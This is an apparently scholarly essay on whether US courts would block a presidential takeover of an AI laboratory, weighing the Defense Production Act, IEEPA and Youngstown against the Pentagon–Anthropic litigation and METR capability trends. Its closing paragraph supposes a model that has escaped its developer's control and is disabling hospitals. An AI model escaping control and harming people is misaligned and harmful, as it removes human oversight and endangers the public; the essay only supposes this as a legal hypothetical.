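In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang opposed a government crash program because China would see it coming and might sabotage it. That argument concerns whether a takeover would be wise, and a president already afraid of losing the race might not accept it. These are all forecasts, and the nearest thing to evidence is Pete Hegseth's threat in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which he never carried out.

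Lawyers have asked the narrower question of whether existing statutes would support such a program. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) considered a system in which the government would track and license advanced chips and models. Their short answer was "no", because a complete system would need a new law, though they thought several existing laws could support parts of it.

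Evan Ward, who heads a Pentagon office on the defense industry, worries that lawsuits could defeat a mobilization even if the government eventually won them. In *Is Mobilization a Major Question?* (2025), he imagines a crisis over Taiwan in early 2027. The president uses the Defense Production Act to make the largest defense contractors build new weapons ahead of older ones and some foreign orders. The contractors, who earn about 40 percent of their revenue abroad, sue under the major questions doctrine. Judges refuse to dismiss the suits, and the litigation takes months or years.

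Ward draws a rough scale from the student loan case. A program costing $50 billion would raise a major question, and the Court might call one costing $500 billion "staggering". He admits this is an oversimplification, but almost any serious mobilization would reach $50 billion, as would the takeover of a company as valuable as Anthropic.

Ward's scenario exaggerates the delay, because contractors who sued would still have to obey the order unless a judge granted an injunction. Ward also treats *Youngstown* as a ruling on the limits of the Defense Production Act, but Truman's lawyers had chosen not to rely on that law. And the Act expressly lets a president put some contracts ahead of others, so the order in his scenario would hardly stretch it. His argument is stronger for a takeover, which the Act does not mention. Ward's remedy would help in either case. He wants the Pentagon to tell Congress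 now what it would do in a mobilization, so that Congress can write clear permission into the Act.

### What differs from past wars

| Feature of an AI race | Which way it pushes judges | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|
| Judges cannot see how a model will behave | Toward deference | The D.C. Circuit's Anthropic ruling |
| Evidence about the rival's progress is secret | Toward deference | Adnan Latif's appeal |
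| Falling behind might be permanent | Toward deference | The saboteurs' case, *Quirin* |
| No surrender or treaty would mark the end | Toward deference, though less as years pass | The Guantánamo cases |
| The companies can afford to sue | Toward resistance | *Youngstown* |
| The property is in the United States and mostly American | Toward resistance | *Youngstown* |
| The statutes are older than the technology | Toward resistance | The tariff and eviction cases |
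| Nobody is fighting | Toward resistance | The tariff case |

The opacity of AI models helps the government less than it seems to. Judge Rao's description of Claude as a black box favored the Pentagon, but Judge Lin used the same phrase against it, finding Anthropic's technology no riskier than any other "black box" model, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Officials can't see inside a model much better than judges can, and the engineers who understand it best usually work for the company.

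Secrecy is a more serious problem. The government would have to show that, say, a Chinese laboratory was about to overtake an American one, and the evidence might come from a spy. The company would not see that evidence, but its engineers may know a good deal about how hard the next step is, so they could help a judge test the claim if she gave them a summary.

The fear of permanently losing an AI race is the strongest reason for judges to defer, and it extends Posner and Vermeule's argument that a judge's mistakes do more harm in an emergency. A ruling for the eight saboteurs in 1942 would not have lost the war, but in an AI race an official could swear that a single injunction might give a rival permanent superiority. He could swear the same thing every month for ten years, however, and a judge who always accepted it would never rule against him. The race's lack of an end date makes this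 worse, though a judge might eventually ask whether the facts behind the emergency still held, as the Supreme Court did about Washington's housing shortage in 1924.

On the other side, courts have recently ruled for domestic companies facing vague security claims. The Trump administration ordered companies to stop building offshore wind farms, citing national security, and five courts let the work continue. In August 2026, Judge Karin Immergut ordered the Pentagon to resume its reviews of wind projects. The Maritime Executive's *Judge Orders US Defense Department to Resume Review of Wind Energy Projects* (2026) reports that officials said drones abroad had revealed new threats, and that the judge told them to ask Congress if they wanted different rules. The administration has since started buying back the leases, which achieves part of what the courts refused to allow.

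Farber, an environmental law scholar, argues in *The National Security Scam* (2026) that judges are becoming skeptical of the administration's national security claims because it makes them so often. Wind farms are an easy case, though, because few judges would fear that letting a developer finish a turbine could cause the country to lose a war.

AI companies that can afford to sue may also choose not to, because they depend on the government for contracts, permits and export licenses. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) reports that on the day the Pentagon called Anthropic a risk, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which OpenAI said kept similar limits on surveillance and weapons. If a laboratory's managers accept government control in a contract, as Aschenbrenner expects, nobody may have standing to object, since customers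 and employees would struggle to show an injury that a court can remedy. The courts would then fail the first test of a meaningful check without hearing a case.

The companies are not popular either. A Quinnipiac poll found that 71 percent of people wanted stricter limits on AI, and 73 percent would oppose a new data center in their community. The poll is weak evidence of whether they would support a takeover. But if the strategic account is right that judges rely on the public to punish a president who ignores them, judges might doubt that voters would defend an AI company.

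Fighting could break out overnight during an AI race. In *Youngstown*, Justice Black refused to treat American steel mills as part of the theater of war, although soldiers were dying in Korea. A war over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's most advanced chips, would put AI much closer to the fighting than steel was in 1952.

### Would a late win restore anything?

The Supreme Court ended Truman's seizure of the steel mills after 55 days. Anthropic waited 177 days from the formal designation on March 3 to Judge Lin's final judgment on August 27. An AI laboratory may change far more than a steel mill does in either period.

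METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of about four months. The table applies both rates to the time courts have taken.

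| Ruling | Days from start | Growth if length doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin's first injunction for Anthropic | 27 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| *Youngstown* | 55 | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| Lin's final judgment | 177 | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| Median Supreme Court defeat in the economic cases | About 335 | 6.7 times | 14 times |

Suppose the government takes over a laboratory whose best model can finish tasks that take a person 20 hours. It diverts the laboratory's chips to military work and stops training new models. After 177 days, a judge returns the company to its owners. At the slower rate of progress, a competitor that the government left alone would by then have a model that handles 55-hour tasks. The owners would get their buildings back, but customers would no longer want their model and some of their engineers would have left.

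If the government seized an AI laboratory and kept training models at full speed, the owners would get back a better laboratory than they lost. But officials could keep copies of its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A judge could order them to delete the copies but would struggle to check that they had done so on classified computers. The judge also couldn't undo anything the military had already done with a model after removing its safeguards.

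Even a late win would let the owners decide what to build next, which may matter more than the model they lost, and the ruling would bind the next president. The owners might also get compensation, although the steel case left it unclear whether the government must pay for an illegal seizure. The comparison is limited because METR says its tests can't reliably measure the strongest recent models, and the ability to complete longer tasks is not the same as more profit or military power.

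Delay can hurt the government too. If the United States led its rival by three months, an injunction that stopped a useful program for 55 days could use up well over half of that lead. Both sides would therefore claim harm that no later ruling could repair, and the judge's first decision would probably settle most of what mattered. The D.C. Circuit made such a decision in April when it refused to suspend the Anthropic designation.

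### Four ways to take over a laboratory

The predictions below are inferences, because no court has ruled on the takeover of an AI laboratory. The percentages are rough judgments of how likely each result is. They apply if the president puts a government manager in charge of a mostly American-owned laboratory, the company sues, and the country is not in a major war. They refer to the final ruling, which could come too late.

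| What the president relies on | Likely result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A new statute that authorizes the takeover | The government keeps control and pays for it | About 90% |
| The Defense Production Act | The company regains control but must still fill government orders first | About 75% |
| IEEPA | The company regains control, though the government can block many foreign deals | About 85% |
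| The president's constitutional powers alone | The company regains control | About 90% |

**A new statute.** All five economic cases in which a legislature had approved the particular kind of measure support this prediction, as do Jackson's first category in *Youngstown* and the appeals court ruling on Montgomery Ward. The company would mostly argue about price. Its best remaining claim would be free speech. Lee and colleagues suggest that the values a company trains into a model may count as expression, so a law that made engineers train different ones might violate the First Amendment. The prediction would fail if Congress refused to pay, or if it singled out one company to punish it, since the Constitution forbids laws that punish named people without a trial.

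A law letting the president take over an AI company would be his safest legal basis for doing so, and probably the hardest to obtain. Democrats won a 56 to 44 Senate majority and at least 259 House seats in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and they take control in January. The proposals described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) range from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence. Congress therefore seems more likely to restrain AI companies than to let President Trump run one. An attack or a sudden Chinese breakthrough could change that within a week.

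The government has a strong case for some lesser measures under the Defense Production Act, which lets a president put military orders first and demand information from companies. President Biden used the information power in 2023 to make AI developers report on their most powerful models, and Bullock and colleagues thought the public objections to this were legally weak. A judge would probably also let the Pentagon buy access to a model ahead of other customers.

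The president would have a weaker legal case for running the company. Congress let four of the original Act's seven titles lapse, including the one that let the president requisition property. A judge who reasoned as the *Youngstown* majority did would conclude that Congress had taken that power back. The tariff ruling's narrow reading of "regulate" also helps the company, and three of the justices in that majority would require clear authorization from Congress.

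The government's best reply is that the Act lets the president "allocate" facilities, and a data center is a facility. He might assign all of a laboratory's computing to a government project without claiming to run the company. That would give him much of the control he wanted, and it is the main reason the confidence is only 75 percent. Courts have barely considered the allocation power since the Korean War. The D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate" in the Anthropic case suggests that some judges would also read "allocate" broadly.

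An order to retrain a model so that it stops refusing certain tasks falls between buying a product and running a company. The government would say that it was ordering a product to its own specifications, as it does with aircraft. The company would answer that the Act lets officials have their orders filled first for products it sells, but doesn't let them force it to create one it has refused to sell. The company would probably win, but its odds would be little better than even. Either prediction would change if Congress amended the Act as Ward proposes, or if two more justices joined Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito in exempting foreign affairs statutes from the major questions doctrine.

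Because IEEPA covers only foreign interests, a president could most easily use it to block a laboratory's deals with Chinese customers. The August grid order shows how a president might write such a ban. The government would argue that foreign investors own part of the laboratory and that IEEPA lets the president "direct and compel" the use of foreign-linked property. In 2002, an appeals court let the government freeze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, because its money was meant to benefit foreigners.

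But a small foreign stake is a weak basis for taking over an American company. IEEPA allows a president to confiscate property only if the country is in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only from foreigners he links to the hostilities or the attack. After the tariff ruling, a judge would be unlikely to find a wider power in the statute's general language. That prediction would be much less certain if a rival government secretly controlled the laboratory.

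A president might instead try Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, a more obscure emergency law that lets the president close or control radio stations and certain electronic devices in a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues think "devices" might include computers and servers, but they consider the law unlikely to be used for AI. The section describes devices that could serve as navigational aids, so a judge would probably not apply it to a data center.

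*Youngstown* is almost the same case as a president seizing an AI laboratory under his constitutional powers alone. In peacetime, he would have a weaker claim than Truman had during a war, and the lapse of the Defense Production Act's requisition title would put him in the lowest of Jackson's three categories of presidential power. The justices have repeated Jackson's reasoning ever since, most recently in the tariff case.

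Anthropic's defeat on its own *Youngstown* argument does not weaken this prediction much, because Trump had ordered his own agencies to stop buying a product, and a president has far more control over them than over a private company. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (The National Law Review, 2026) notes that Judge Lin rejected the argument under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), in which the Supreme Court held that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Still, *Dalton* gives a president a reason to cite some statute, however weak, since that makes it harder to turn the dispute into a constitutional one. A company would then do better to sue the official who carries out the order, as the steel companies sued Secretary Sawyer.

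An attack in progress would be the most likely exception, and Justices Burton and Clark left room for one in *Youngstown*. If a model had escaped its developer's control and was disabling hospitals, few judges would order soldiers out of the data center that day. Judges would be much less patient if the soldiers stayed for months and used the data center to train the next model.
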